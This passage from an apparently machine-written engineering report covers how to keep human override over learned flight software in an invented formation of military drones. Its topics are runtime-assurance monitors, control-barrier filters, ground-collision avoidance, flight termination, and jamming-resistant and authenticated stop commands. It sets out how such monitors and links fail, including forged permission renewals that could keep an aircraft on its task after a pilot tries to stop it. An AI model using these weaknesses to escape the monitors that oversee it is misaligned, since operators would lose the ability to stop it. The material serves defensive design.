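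The override should therefore take effect where the learned component can no longer change the result. It can act directly on the actuators, which move the control surfaces and throttle, or hand control to a verified controller, meaning software whose behaviour engineers have checked against its specification. An aircraft with nobody on board needs a verified controller, because something has to keep flying it. On Three, the command receiver would operate a switch that disconnects the learned software from the control surfaces and connects a hand-written autopilot to fly the holding circle.

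If the switch were positioned to replace only the planner, the learned manoeuvre software would still fly the circle, and the pilot's override would again depend on that software's training.

Shared parts can also make the override depend on the learned software. If both programs run on one computer, a crash of the learned software may stop the autopilot too. If the autopilot gets its position from the learned perception software, it may circle in the wrong place. A simple first check is to turn off the learned software on the ground and see whether the override switch still works.

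### Runtime assurance step by step

Software can operate the same switch when no person is quick enough. This is runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a verified backup when a limit is near. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces it to the "Simplex architecture", a name that Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Lui Sha used for aerospace in 2001. Sha called the idea "using simplicity to control complexity". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how the parts work together.

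The complex controller proposes a command many times a second. It can be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot, and the safety argument doesn't depend on how it produces its commands.

The monitor has to check whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits, which is a harder test than whether the aircraft is within them now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything but can't be stopped in time. They call the states that break no limit the constraint set. The safe set is the smaller set of states from which the controller can keep every limit from then on.

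Engineers can calculate the safe set before the flight and store it, but this becomes impractical for complicated aircraft. The alternative is to simulate the backup on board. The switching rule then has four steps:

1. Predict the state the aircraft would reach if it carried out the proposed command for one time step.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state.
3. Pass the command on if the simulated flight breaks no limit and ends in a state that the backup can maintain, such as a holding circle.
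4. Otherwise, ignore the command and fly the backup.

The rule works because the previous cycle has shown that the backup is safe from the current state. However, the simulation has to be accurate, and errors tend to grow with the length of the simulated flight.

The backup controller can be much less capable than the software it replaces. It may only need to brake a ground vehicle to a halt or fly a fixed-wing aircraft in a circle. Some designers put most of the verification effort into the backup. Others let an unverified program suggest escape routes, as long as the monitor checks each one and the aircraft keeps the last route that passed. The aircraft then still has a route to follow if the program fails to find a new one.

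The last step is returning control to the planner. An unlatched design does this as soon as the danger has passed, which can cause chattering, in which the planner steers towards the line, the backup turns away, and the planner steers back. A latched design keeps the backup engaged until a separate condition holds, such as a set time or a person's approval. Three could use different conditions for different triggers. After an automatic turn, the planner could resume once the aircraft has a comfortable margin, but after the pilot presses the suspend switch, only a person should be able to release it.

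ASTM turned the approach into a standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), allows a human to be either the complex controller or the backup. One appendix covers a machine-learning autopilot. In the draft version that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the pilot is a second backup who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

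Nagarajan and colleagues also explain two rules that affect override design. The first is that the monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the assurance level that the complex controller's job would require, so a low-assurance monitor can't make a safety-critical planner acceptable. The second is that every operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the system safe, or the developer must prohibit operation there. For example, if jamming prevents Three's monitor from fixing Three's position to within a kilometre, Three has to stay more than a kilometre further from the commander's line than it otherwise would.

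Because the safety argument rests on these verified parts, a developer can change the learned software without verifying them again, which is a big advantage when engineers retrain that software often. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance adds to confidence in the complex controller and doesn't replace it.

### How much room a turn needs

The monitor's reaction time determines how close to a boundary the aircraft can fly. An aircraft at speed v in a level turn at bank angle φ follows a circle of radius

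R = v² / (g tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.35 kilometres. As with the warning distance for the suspend switch, an aircraft heading straight at a boundary needs this radius plus the distance it flies before the turn starts.

If a monitor reacts in 0.5 seconds, the aircraft flies another 100 metres and needs about 2.45 kilometres in all. If a person takes 10 seconds to react, it flies another 2 kilometres and needs about 4.35 kilometres. Neither total includes the roll into the bank, which could add up to 400 metres if it took two seconds.

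If the planner suddenly turns Three towards the line from more than 4.35 kilometres away, the pilot has time to intervene. Between 4.35 and 2.45 kilometres, only the monitor can prevent a crossing. Within 2.45 kilometres, a 60-degree turn is too late, whether the pilot or the monitor orders it. The monitor must therefore keep the planner from pointing Three straight at the line within that distance.

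An intervention has to be automatic if the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment the backup can work is shorter than the operator's latency budget. This applies to a late turn away from a boundary, the ground or another aircraft, and to blocking a weapon release outside the authorised area, since nobody can reverse a release. The pilot can keep decisions that allow more time, such as vetoing a route that Three will fly in several minutes, correcting a label before the group acts on it or sending an aircraft home. The pilot can do none of these when the link is down, so the lost-link behaviour also has to be automatic.

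### Limiting a command instead of replacing it

A switch set for the last moment leaves the planner alone until then and suddenly applies full bank. A control-barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function h that measures the remaining safety margin and is zero or positive everywhere in the safe set. For an aircraft heading straight at the line, h is the distance to the line minus 2.35 kilometres. More generally, for an aircraft at distance d whose heading is θ degrees away from the direct route to the line,

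h = d − R(1 − sin θ)

because an aircraft that has already turned partly away needs less room. The control-barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it may shrink. At zero it may not shrink at all, so an aircraft that starts inside the safe set stays there. At each moment, the software on board chooses the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the condition.

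The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, with k constant. Flying straight at the line reduces the margin by 200 metres per second. If k is 0.1 per second, the condition permits this only while the margin is at least 2,000 metres, so the filter begins turning the aircraft 4.35 kilometres from the line. If k is 2 per second, it begins at 2.45 kilometres. A filter that intervenes gently can therefore need as much extra distance as a pilot who reacts slowly.

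Suppose k is 0.1 and the planner points Three at the line with 1,000 metres of margin left. The margin may then shrink by at most 100 metres per second. Staying within that limit takes half the maximum turn rate, or a bank of about 41 degrees. If the planner's command already turns Three that hard, the override passes it unchanged.

The guarantee fails if no available command satisfies the condition. In this example one always exists, because a full 60-degree turn keeps the margin constant. Using the plain distance to the line as h would not work, because banking changes the heading first and the distance only later, so the filter would have no command that affects dh/dt. A real design must also allow for roll time, wind and sensor error, because the guarantee applies to the model and the aircraft will behave differently. Formally proving the switching logic is a separate step.

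### What US fighters have shown

The override with the best public record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The instructor gave the right order over a working radio, but the student couldn't carry it out. Auto GCAS didn't need him to respond because it acted directly on the aircraft.

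Auto GCAS predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path plus a safety buffer would meet the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's requirements in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". The system must not endanger the aircraft or pilot, and it must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.

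Preventing collisions comes last in Auto GCAS's order of priorities, which Hobbs and colleagues consider critical to the system's acceptance. Because of this order, the system must not activate during refuelling or landing, at too low a speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or turn the system off.

The designers' main difficulty was nuisance activations, in which the system takes over although the pilot has the situation under control. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and triggered a recovery when they were no longer comfortable waiting. The researchers used these choices to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. An activation after that threshold is not counted as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already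 have pulled up. Pilots can also choose a setting for low flying that has smaller buffers but gives less protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

A false activation in an uncrewed aircraft would interrupt the task and disturb the formation. If it happened often, the commander might loosen the limits until they no longer protected anything.

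Airman Magazine reports that testing up to 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the zero-failure formula, this supports a reliability of about 0.998 at 95% confidence, if the pull-ups were independent and representative. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023).

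The potential benefit is large, since flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, puts the preventable share of these crashes at 98% on its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The number of saves doesn't include how many equipped aircraft still hit the ground, or how often the system pulled up for no reason. Missing data of this kind had already caused trouble for the programme. According to Airman Magazine, when Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed it in 2003 after an earlier halt, the accident study he received contained no denominators. Once he added flying hours, the data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

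Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Its record is good evidence that a monitor and a simple backup can work in a fast aircraft, but weaker evidence about restraining a learned controller. Pilots rarely fly at the ground, whereas a badly trained planner might approach a limit many times a day. At a reliability of 0.998 per approach, 1,000 approaches would produce two failures on average. Hobbs and Li nonetheless consider runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, because engineers cannot yet prove enough about neural networks directly.

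### If the backup fails

Designers have two harsher options if the backup controller fails or cannot bring the aircraft under control.

| Option | What it does | What must still work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller | Flies the aircraft in place of the learned software | Sensors, a flight computer and the control surfaces | An aircraft that can continue or go home |
| Hardware cut-off | Breaks a connection, such as the learned software's output or the engine's fuel supply | The cut-off device and its trigger | Controlled flight if a backup takes over; otherwise a glide or a crash |
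| Flight termination | Ends the flight, for example by moving the control surfaces so that the aircraft cannot glide | A receiver, power supply and arming device, all separate from the rest of the aircraft | A crash, ideally in an empty area |

A hardware cut-off is attractive because software cannot override a broken circuit. It may be enough on a parked aircraft. In flight, cutting off the learned software helps only if a backup takes over, and an aircraft may keep gliding for a long time after its engine is stopped. From a height of 5 kilometres, an aircraft that glides 10 metres for every metre it descends could travel 50 kilometres in still air.

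The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets requirements for US test ranges. A termination system must have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence, the same figure as in the older federal regulation. The ranges consider this requirement met if the developer complies with the standard's design rules, component tests and pre-flight checks.

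RCC 319 is also a good model of an override that bypasses the complex software. The termination system must keep working despite any failure elsewhere in the vehicle or any single fault of its own. In the standard's recommended design, the terminate signal goes from the receiver directly to the arming devices. A remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot has an independent termination path and a second terminate command on its normal control link. The independent path takes priority over the normal link. A developer can propose another solution, but the range's safety office must approve it.

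Termination must be irrevocable, and it must bring such aircraft down inside an area cleared of people. Clearing an area is possible on a test range but usually not in a combat zone. Termination makes more sense over empty ground than above a town, where Three would probably do less harm if it kept flying under a poor backup. The German Aerospace Center used termination in a design for low-altitude cargo aircraft, described by Nagarajan and colleagues. If the aircraft leaves its permitted area, the system automatically ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area.

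### Objections to automatic protection

A monitor covers only the hazards its designers gave it. If Three's monitor has the coordinates of the commander's line, it can stop Three from crossing. It cannot stop the perception software from labelling a civilian mast as an air-defence radar and passing the label to the group, because a wrong label breaks no limit on Three's movement. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace, 2020) argued that a learned component may still contain surprises but the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. This is true only if a monitor covers the hazards those surprises lead to.

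Designers can add monitors at more levels. Hobbs and colleagues describe an uncrewed aircraft with separate monitors for stability, guidance, waypoints and task allocation, and an STPA hazard list can help show which monitors are missing. But a monitor for labels needs independent information to check them against. A database of civilian masts would help check labels on older masts, but not on one built last month. The objection therefore still applies to errors of judgement about the outside world, and people need to keep a veto over actions based on those judgements.

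In a formation, a backup that is safe for one aircraft can endanger another. Suppose Two and Three fly side by side, 500 metres apart, towards the line. If their backups turn them towards each other at 60 degrees of bank, their paths meet after about 5.5 seconds, even though both monitors have protected the line correctly. The safety calculation therefore has to include the positions and speeds of both aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. Even at 30 metres, the two aircraft aren't safe if they are closing too fast to avoid a collision.

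The designers could have every backup turn its aircraft in the same direction. Aircraft Two and Three would then keep their spacing, but only if they started turning at the same time, which might depend on the network. Separate altitudes would be more robust because each aircraft could stay at its assigned altitude without receiving messages from the others.

Combining several kinds of protection is harder. One approach, Auto ICAS, merges ground and mid-air collision avoidance so that a turn away from another aircraft cannot lead into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that it finds better manoeuvres than separate systems would but adds considerable cost and time. The alternative keeps the monitors separate and deals with the most urgent danger first. This is easier to verify and upgrade, but the aircraft may cross a boundary while avoiding the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe the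 design of multiple backups as an open research area.

An automatic monitor can also take authority away from the operator. Suppose a missile is approaching Three and the pilot orders Three across the commander's line to escape. The monitor blocks the order if it has to pass through the monitor, but if the order bypasses it, a pilot working from an outdated position on the display could steer Three into Two.

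Auto GCAS resolves the conflict in the pilot's favour by providing an interrupt and an off switch. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system. But that pilot is in the aircraft and risks their own life by turning the protection off, whereas the pilot of the formation would be turning it off for other aircraft and for people on the ground, over a link that may be slow. RCC 319 instead leaves control of termination with the range's safety staff, unless the range waives this requirement.

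A single off switch is therefore too crude for the formation. The pilot's orders should override the learned software but still pass through the monitor. The requirements should specify who may lift each limit and for how long. They might let the pilot suspend the line for 30 seconds to save an aircraft, with a warning to the commander, while the minimum separation between aircraft stays in force.

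## Getting the command through when the network is slow, jammed or cut

The override switch on aircraft Three does nothing until an order reaches it. In a crewed aircraft, a few metres of cable connect the pilot's controls to the machinery. In the invented formation, the fighter, the ground station and the four uncrewed aircraft are all in different places and learn about one another only through messages, which can arrive late, out of order or not at all. An override can therefore fail even when nothing on any aircraft is broken. FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) single out what happens in a communication failure as a technical challenge for the European programme.

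### How links fail

A weak radio link can delay messages without losing them. *AQUILA* (2025) describes flights in which a fixed-wing drone spiralled up to 500 metres while connected to an LTE mobile network. The network lost no packets at any altitude, but some arrived late, because LTE favours reliable delivery over speed. For a suspend command, a long delay can be as bad as a loss. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on military networks, holds that safety-critical traffic has no value once it has missed its deadline.

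Typical delays are a poor guide to the worst ones. In *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) sent drone commands over a 5G network with a commercial core while another device generated hostile traffic. Of the test signals that came back, half made the round trip in under 25 milliseconds and 95% in under 32, but the slowest 1% took at least 600. Of 210 commands, 12 did not reach the aircraft while the researchers were logging; the figure was 34 of 209 when the hostile traffic came in short bursts. The aircraft stayed connected throughout, so an indicator showing only connection status would have looked normal.

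Orders can also fail to reach an aircraft while its status reports still get through, because an aircraft at height has a direct line of sight to more sources of interference than its controller on the ground. Lee, Maeng and colleagues (2025) examine this imbalance in *Interference-Asymmetric UAV Remote Control Links*. It leaves the link to the aircraft more exposed to interference than the link back.

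All of this happens without radio jamming. *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) describes constant, reactive and deceptive jamming. A reactive jammer starts only after the other side has begun to transmit. It is harder to find, and a frequency that seems clear can become useless as soon as the pilot sends something. In deceptive jamming, the attacker poses as an authorised participant.

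Measurements of military links under jamming are rarely public, so most open figures come from civilian networks or simulations. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) cites a study in which vehicles trained under simulated jamming had a 40% higher mission success rate than vehicles using traditional protocols. This figure doesn't show how likely a stop command is to arrive.

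Losing a relay can split a group into parts that cannot communicate with each other, which engineers call a partition. If Two relays Three's messages and jamming cuts off Two, the pilot loses contact with both. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* recommends dedicated relays that fly high and stay up for a long time. Such a relay would help the formation but would also be an obvious target.

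After the link is cut, the pilot's screen still shows the last report, and a frozen symbol looks much like an aircraft in steady flight. The display should therefore show the age of each report and change the aircraft's state to "unknown" when the report is too old. It should also distinguish between an order that the fighter has sent, one that Three has received and one that Three is carrying out. Civil rules already require some of this. Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) requires a real-time indication of link quality and an alert if the system that monitors the link fails. It adapts the standards of the UN aviation agency ICAO with effect from 26 November 2026.

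### The odds for four aircraft

The probability that all four aircraft obey the suspend command must be at least 0.99. If they fail independently, each must obey with a probability of about 0.9975 (0.9975⁴ ≈ 0.99), or fail no more than about once in 400 commands. This is enough even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one aircraft fails is at most 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01. It leaves no allowance for a slow pilot, so the network must be more reliable than this.

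Suppose the network loses 10% of messages, each independently of the others. If the fighter sends one copy of the command to each of the four aircraft, all four receive it 66% of the time. If it sends three copies to each, the chance that a given aircraft misses all three is 1 in 1,000 (0.1³), and the chance that every aircraft receives at least one copy rises to 99.6%. Three copies sent 0.3 seconds apart still fit within the one second allotted to the network in the latency budget.

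A relay reduces this gain. If an order to Three passes through Two and each hop loses 10% of copies, 19% of the copies fail, and all three copies of an order fail about once in 146 times. A fourth copy lowers this to about once in 770.

Repeating a command does little against jamming, which can block all the copies at once. If 2% of suspend commands are sent while jamming blocks everything for several seconds, all the copies of those commands to all four aircraft fail, and the probability that the whole group receives the order in time drops to about 0.976. Even sending a hundred copies could not raise it above 0.98. The 2% may be optimistic, because an enemy has most reason to jam when the pilot most needs the switch.

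Field evidence also counts against assuming that message losses are independent. *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (2026) reports that, even in static deployments, network performance could depart from the standard noise distributions and need models that change over time. According to *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025), one disrupted link in a group can cascade into a network-wide loss of communication. Sending copies of a command helps against scattered losses, but against jamming the formation needs a second route that the same jammer doesn't cover, or a way to stop that requires no message.

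### Why the pilot can't be certain

Suppose Three confirms every order and one confirmation doesn't arrive. The pilot can't tell whether the order or the confirmation was lost. If the fighter also acknowledges each confirmation and one of those acknowledgements doesn't arrive, Three's software can't tell whether the pilot knows the order got through.

Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy valley and will win only if they attack together. Their messengers must cross the valley, where the enemy may capture them. Each general wants to attack only if the other is certain to attack too.

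No exchange of messages can guarantee that both generals attack together if any messenger might be captured. If some plan could, there would be one that used the fewest messages. The general who sends its last message can't know whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. Because the plan guarantees a joint attack, the other general must also attack even if that message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the plan would work without it, which contradicts its being the shortest. Better radios make losses less likely, but the proof holds as long as a message can be lost.

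An override can still work despite this result, because Three can stop as soon as the order arrives, whether or not the pilot ever learns that it did. Designers should prefer orders like this, which one aircraft can carry out safely without knowing what the others have received, over orders such as a turn that Two and Three must begin together.

A transfer of control is harder, because a lost message can leave two people in charge or nobody. One solution is to keep the only valid record of who is in control on Three. Its software gives each transfer a new number and rejects task orders that carry an old one. The display in the fighter may be wrong for a while, but Three still takes its tasks from only one controller. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority sensibly requires the receiving station to confirm that its link to the aircraft is good enough before a handover begins.

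Even with clear records, orders can conflict. Suppose the pilot suspends the group just as the ground operator, who is taking over Two and Three, sends both a new route. Two receives the suspend command first and Three receives the route first. If each obeys the last message it receives, Two will fly the new route and Three will circle. Timestamps would let both aircraft put the orders in the same sequence, but the later order could still be the wrong one to follow.

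A safer rule is that a suspend command from any authorised controller overrides every task order until a named person releases it, regardless of the sequence in which they arrive. The release has to identify the suspend command it cancels, because otherwise a delayed release could undo a newer suspend command. Under this rule one person's mistake can stop the whole group, but that is usually a risk worth taking.

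### Permission that runs out

Under expiring authorisation, Three continues its task only while it keeps receiving permission, which the fighter renews automatically several times a second. When the pilot presses the suspend switch, the fighter sends the command and also stops sending renewals. Jamming that blocks the command also blocks the renewals, so Three still stops its task once its permission lapses.

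This also gets round part of the two generals problem, because the pilot doesn't have to depend on a confirmation that might never arrive. Once the expiry time has passed, the pilot can rely on Three having stopped even if it sends nothing, as long as its timer works and nobody has forged a renewal.

The cost is that Three sometimes stops for no reason. With four renewals a second, the fighter sends 14,400 an hour. If the network loses 10% of them independently, a false expiry happens whenever one renewal arrives and the next n are lost:

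false expiries per hour = 14,400 × 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ

| Missed renewals before expiry | Expiry time | Direct link, 10% loss | Through one relay, 19% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 second | 1.3 an hour | 15 an hour |
| 8 | 2 seconds | One in 7,700 hours | One in 50 hours |

These figures are for one aircraft. On a direct link, one extra second almost eliminates the problem, but that result again depends mostly on the assumption that messages are lost independently. If the link drops out for three seconds once an hour, Three will stop once an hour at the two-second setting, whatever the formula predicts.

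The expiry time also counts toward the latency budget. When the command doesn't get through, the wait for expiry replaces the one second allowed for the network. With a two-second expiry, the worst case becomes 0.5 + 7 + 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 11 seconds, which exceeds the 10-second requirement. The engineer could cut the pilot's time to 6 seconds or send renewals twice as often. With eight renewals a second, Three could wait for eight misses in a row before stopping and still stop after one second, with a false expiry only about once in 3,900 hours.

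However, more frequent renewals give an enemy more transmissions to detect, and renewals sent closer together are more likely to be lost to the same cause. Frequent renewals can also crowd the link. *Reliability of Wi-Fi, LTE, and 5G-Based UAV RC Links in ISM Bands* (2025) cites an experiment in which frequent control signals overflowed the buffers and made control less reliable.

The timer should start from the time stamped on each renewal. If it started on arrival, a renewal delayed five seconds by the network would extend the permission by five seconds. The timer's setting has to allow for normal travel time, so the worst case is slightly longer than 11 seconds.

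Standards define lost-link times differently, which can mislead a buyer. ASTM defines "link timeout" as the time between validating that the link is lost and starting the lost-link procedure. ICAO's "lost C2 Link decision time", as the Sierra Leonean rules reproduce it, is the longest period of inadequate performance permitted before the link counts as lost. If Three's software needs 1.5 seconds to validate a loss, a two-second timeout in ASTM's sense means at least 3.5 seconds without control.

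Designers can also set different times for different functions. Three might block weapon release after one second, stop its task after two and fly home after several minutes. A false expiry at the one-second setting would block only weapon release, and only until the next renewal arrived. No setting guarantees that the pilot is paying attention, because the fighter's computer sends the renewals and would keep sending them if the pilot were looking elsewhere. Their arrival shows that the link works and the suspend switch is off.

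### Flying without a link

Sofia and colleagues write that jamming, terrain or satellite orbits can cut military links for seconds or hours. An aircraft therefore needs lost-link behaviour that suits both short and long outages.

| Behaviour | In its favour in contested airspace | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The aircraft stays where people expect it, and the link may come back | It uses fuel, makes an easy target and may remain inside the jammed area |
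| Return | The aircraft leaves the danger, and people can recover it | An enemy can send the group home by jamming; the route may be predictable or cross friendly air defences |
| Continue | Jamming doesn't stop the mission | Nobody can intervene if the task or the situation was wrong |
| Terminate | The aircraft can't wander off or fall into enemy hands intact | An enemy could destroy the whole group by jamming, and wreckage may hit people |

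An enemy can jam an aircraft's link to trigger whatever the aircraft does when it loses that link, so the designer should ask what the enemy would gain from that response. This is a strong reason not to make termination the normal response in combat.

It also explains the military interest in continuing. Sofia and colleagues argue that in defence a degraded system should often carry on, because inaction can be a mission failure. But this choice reduces controllability the most. For Three, a reasonable compromise would be to continue only with harmless tasks that a person has already approved, such as photographing a fixed area, and to keep weapons blocked and the on-board monitor active.

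For other tasks, the aircraft can carry out the behaviours in sequence. Three aircraft could fly to cleared airspace outside the suspected jamming, hold there for five minutes and then return. Each should have its own holding area and altitude. After the network splits, the planners in the two halves of the group may assign the same task twice, so the aircraft shouldn't act on a merged plan until someone has checked it.

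When the link returns, Sofia and colleagues want the fallback to hand control back to the operator at once. The Sierra Leonean rules require the remote pilot to act before an aircraft leaves the lost-link state. Three can satisfy both if it accepts the pilot's orders immediately but doesn't resume its old task until the pilot tells it to. Otherwise, an unstable link could start and stop the task repeatedly.

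The fallback can also fail. On 2 August 2010, operators in Maryland lost the link to a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter on a test flight. It left its preprogrammed route and entered restricted airspace about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. An onboard program should have sent it back to the airfield immediately, but "that did not happen as planned," a Navy commander said, as quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

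The helicopter travelled 23 miles before the operators switched to another ground station, restored the link and brought it down safely, according to a Navy captain's statement reproduced in The Register (2010). IEEE Spectrum reports that regaining control took about 30 minutes. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second would cover 450 kilometres in that time. A rear admiral blamed a "software logic flaw", and The Register reports that a user's action contributed. The Navy restricted Fire Scout operations afterwards, according to FlightGlobal.

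The lost-link program was the last protection on board, and it failed when nobody could correct it. A second ground station saved the aircraft. The ground operator could do the same for the invented formation, but only if the operator's equipment and radio path don't share the fault that cut off the fighter's communications. Three's hand-written autopilot should also fly the lost-link route.

In its 2026 response to a consultation on drone links, the UK Civil Aviation Authority said it was still working on lost-link procedures in parallel.

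### Protecting the stop command

An enemy who can forge a suspend command can stop all four aircraft with one message. To prevent this, the fighter sends each command with a code calculated from the command's contents and a secret key. Three's receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. A timestamp or counter inside the command lets the receiver reject a copy that someone has recorded and sent again.

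An ordinary checksum catches accidental damage to a command but not deliberate changes, because an attacker who alters the command can calculate a new checksum. The Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025) proposed accepting standard internet checksums as adequate integrity protection for lower-risk drone operations. The authority deals with deliberate attacks separately and suggests measures such as authentication and end-to-end secure connections, depending on the risk.

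Sonaglio and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a laboratory network. They altered navigation commands at a compromised base station, where the radio encryption ends, and the simulated aircraft followed the false course while the ground station's display looked normal. Encrypting the next stretch of the network didn't prevent this, but signing each command from the ground station to the aircraft let the aircraft reject the altered ones. For the same reason, Three must check a code that the fighter created, even when Two delivers the message. Otherwise, a compromised Two could rewrite the pilot's orders.

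Commands in that experiment took about 19 to 20 milliseconds with or without signing. Signing had a larger effect on availability, because the aircraft rejected genuine commands when the researchers set the ground station's clock to the wrong date. A pilot with a faulty clock or an expired key would have the same problem, and sharing keys among coalition partners creates more opportunities for mistakes.

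The strictness of the check should depend on how much harm an error would do. An enemy gains little by forging a suspend command, because jamming would also cause the permission to expire. A forged renewal is worse, since it could keep Three on its task after the pilot has tried to stop it. A forged termination command destroys the aircraft. Renewals, releases and termination therefore need the strictest checks. For a suspend command, the receiver could allow a larger clock error and use a counter to catch repeats, so that a small fault doesn't lock out the pilot.

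### Testing the link

Testers should measure delay while the network carries its full load and some hostile traffic, and count every lost command as late. Sonaglio and colleagues reported that every test signal that came back did so in less than a second, but between 6% and 16% of the commands sent over the commercial core were lost. A supplier who ignored those losses could claim to meet a one-second limit.

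The UK consultation describes availability, the probability that an exchange can start when someone needs it, and continuity, the probability that an available link completes the exchange in time. Their product is the probability that the order gets through. If availability is 0.999, continuity must be at least 0.9985 for that probability to reach 0.9975.

Showing a success rate of at least 0.9975 with 95% confidence takes 1,197 commands without a failure. A computer can send that many in minutes, but they count as independent trials only if the team spreads them over different days, places and interference conditions.

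Testers create partitions by cutting links on purpose. There are 202 ways to split six participants into groups that cannot communicate with each other, few enough to simulate them all. The tests should also include links that fail in only one direction, cuts during a transfer of control, and reconnection between the groups. An aircraft passes if it reaches its specified state within the expiry time and executes no outdated order afterwards. The team also needs long runs on a working link to count false expiries, and runs in which renewals arrive late rather than not at all.

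Security testers replay old commands, alter genuine ones and send commands from a station without authority, all on an isolated network. The aircraft should reject and log each of them. The testers must then check that the aircraft accepts genuine suspend commands sent with the largest permitted clock error, just after a change of keys and during a flood of false messages. The receiver fails if it rejects the pilot's genuine commands more than once in 400 attempts, even if it blocks every forgery.

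## Proving from a model that a safe state can always be reached

Suppose aircraft Three's software does not respond to the suspend command during a six-second attack in a 30-minute flight (invented figures). A pilot who presses the switch at a random moment would encounter this fault about once in 300 presses. A test team would therefore have a 37% chance of completing 299 such trials without a failure and claiming a reliability of 0.99. The claim would be correct, because Three responds to more than 99% of commands sent at random moments. But every failure would occur during an attack, when the pilot most needs the switch.

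A formal proof covers those six seconds as thoroughly as the rest of the flight. The engineer writes a model, a mathematical description of the aircraft's possible states and how it moves between them, and then proves that a property holds in every state the model can reach. The proof applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover any state of the real software that the engineer left out.

### Three mathematical meanings of controllability

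In control theory, a system is controllable if some input can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. Many systems are approximately linear, which means their behaviour fits the equation

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the n state variables, u lists the inputs, A describes how the state changes by itself and B describes how the inputs act on it. Rudolf Kalman's rank condition says that the system is controllable exactly when

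rank [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

The rank counts the independent directions in which the inputs can push the state, directly or through the system's own dynamics.

Suppose the fighter broadcasts a single throttle signal u to Two and Three. Let x₂ and x₃ be the amounts by which they exceed their cruising speed, and let each excess die away at its own rate p:

dx₂/dt = −p₂x₂ + u
dx₃/dt = −p₃x₃ + u

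The matrix [B, AB] has rows (1, −p₂) and (1, −p₃). If the rates are equal, the rows are identical and the rank is 1, so no signal can create a difference between the two speeds. If the rates are 0.100 and 0.101 per second, the rank is 2 and the pair is controllable. But keeping Two 5 metres per second faster than Three with a constant signal would require both to fly about 500 metres per second above their cruising speed.

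Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) argue in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* that engineers should ask whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable. They also point out that a controllable system may not stay in the state it reaches, and that holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least one independent input for each quantity.

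Kalman's condition is useful for designing the autopilot that flies the holding circle. It does not show that an override works, because it assumes that every input arrives and takes effect, and it puts no limit on the input's strength.

Structural controllability extends the idea to networks in which the connections are known but their strengths are not. A network has this property if some choice of nonzero strengths satisfies Kalman's condition, in which case almost every other choice does too. Liu, Slotine and Barabási calculated in 2011 how many independent inputs a network of N nodes needs:

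N_D = max(N − |M|, 1)

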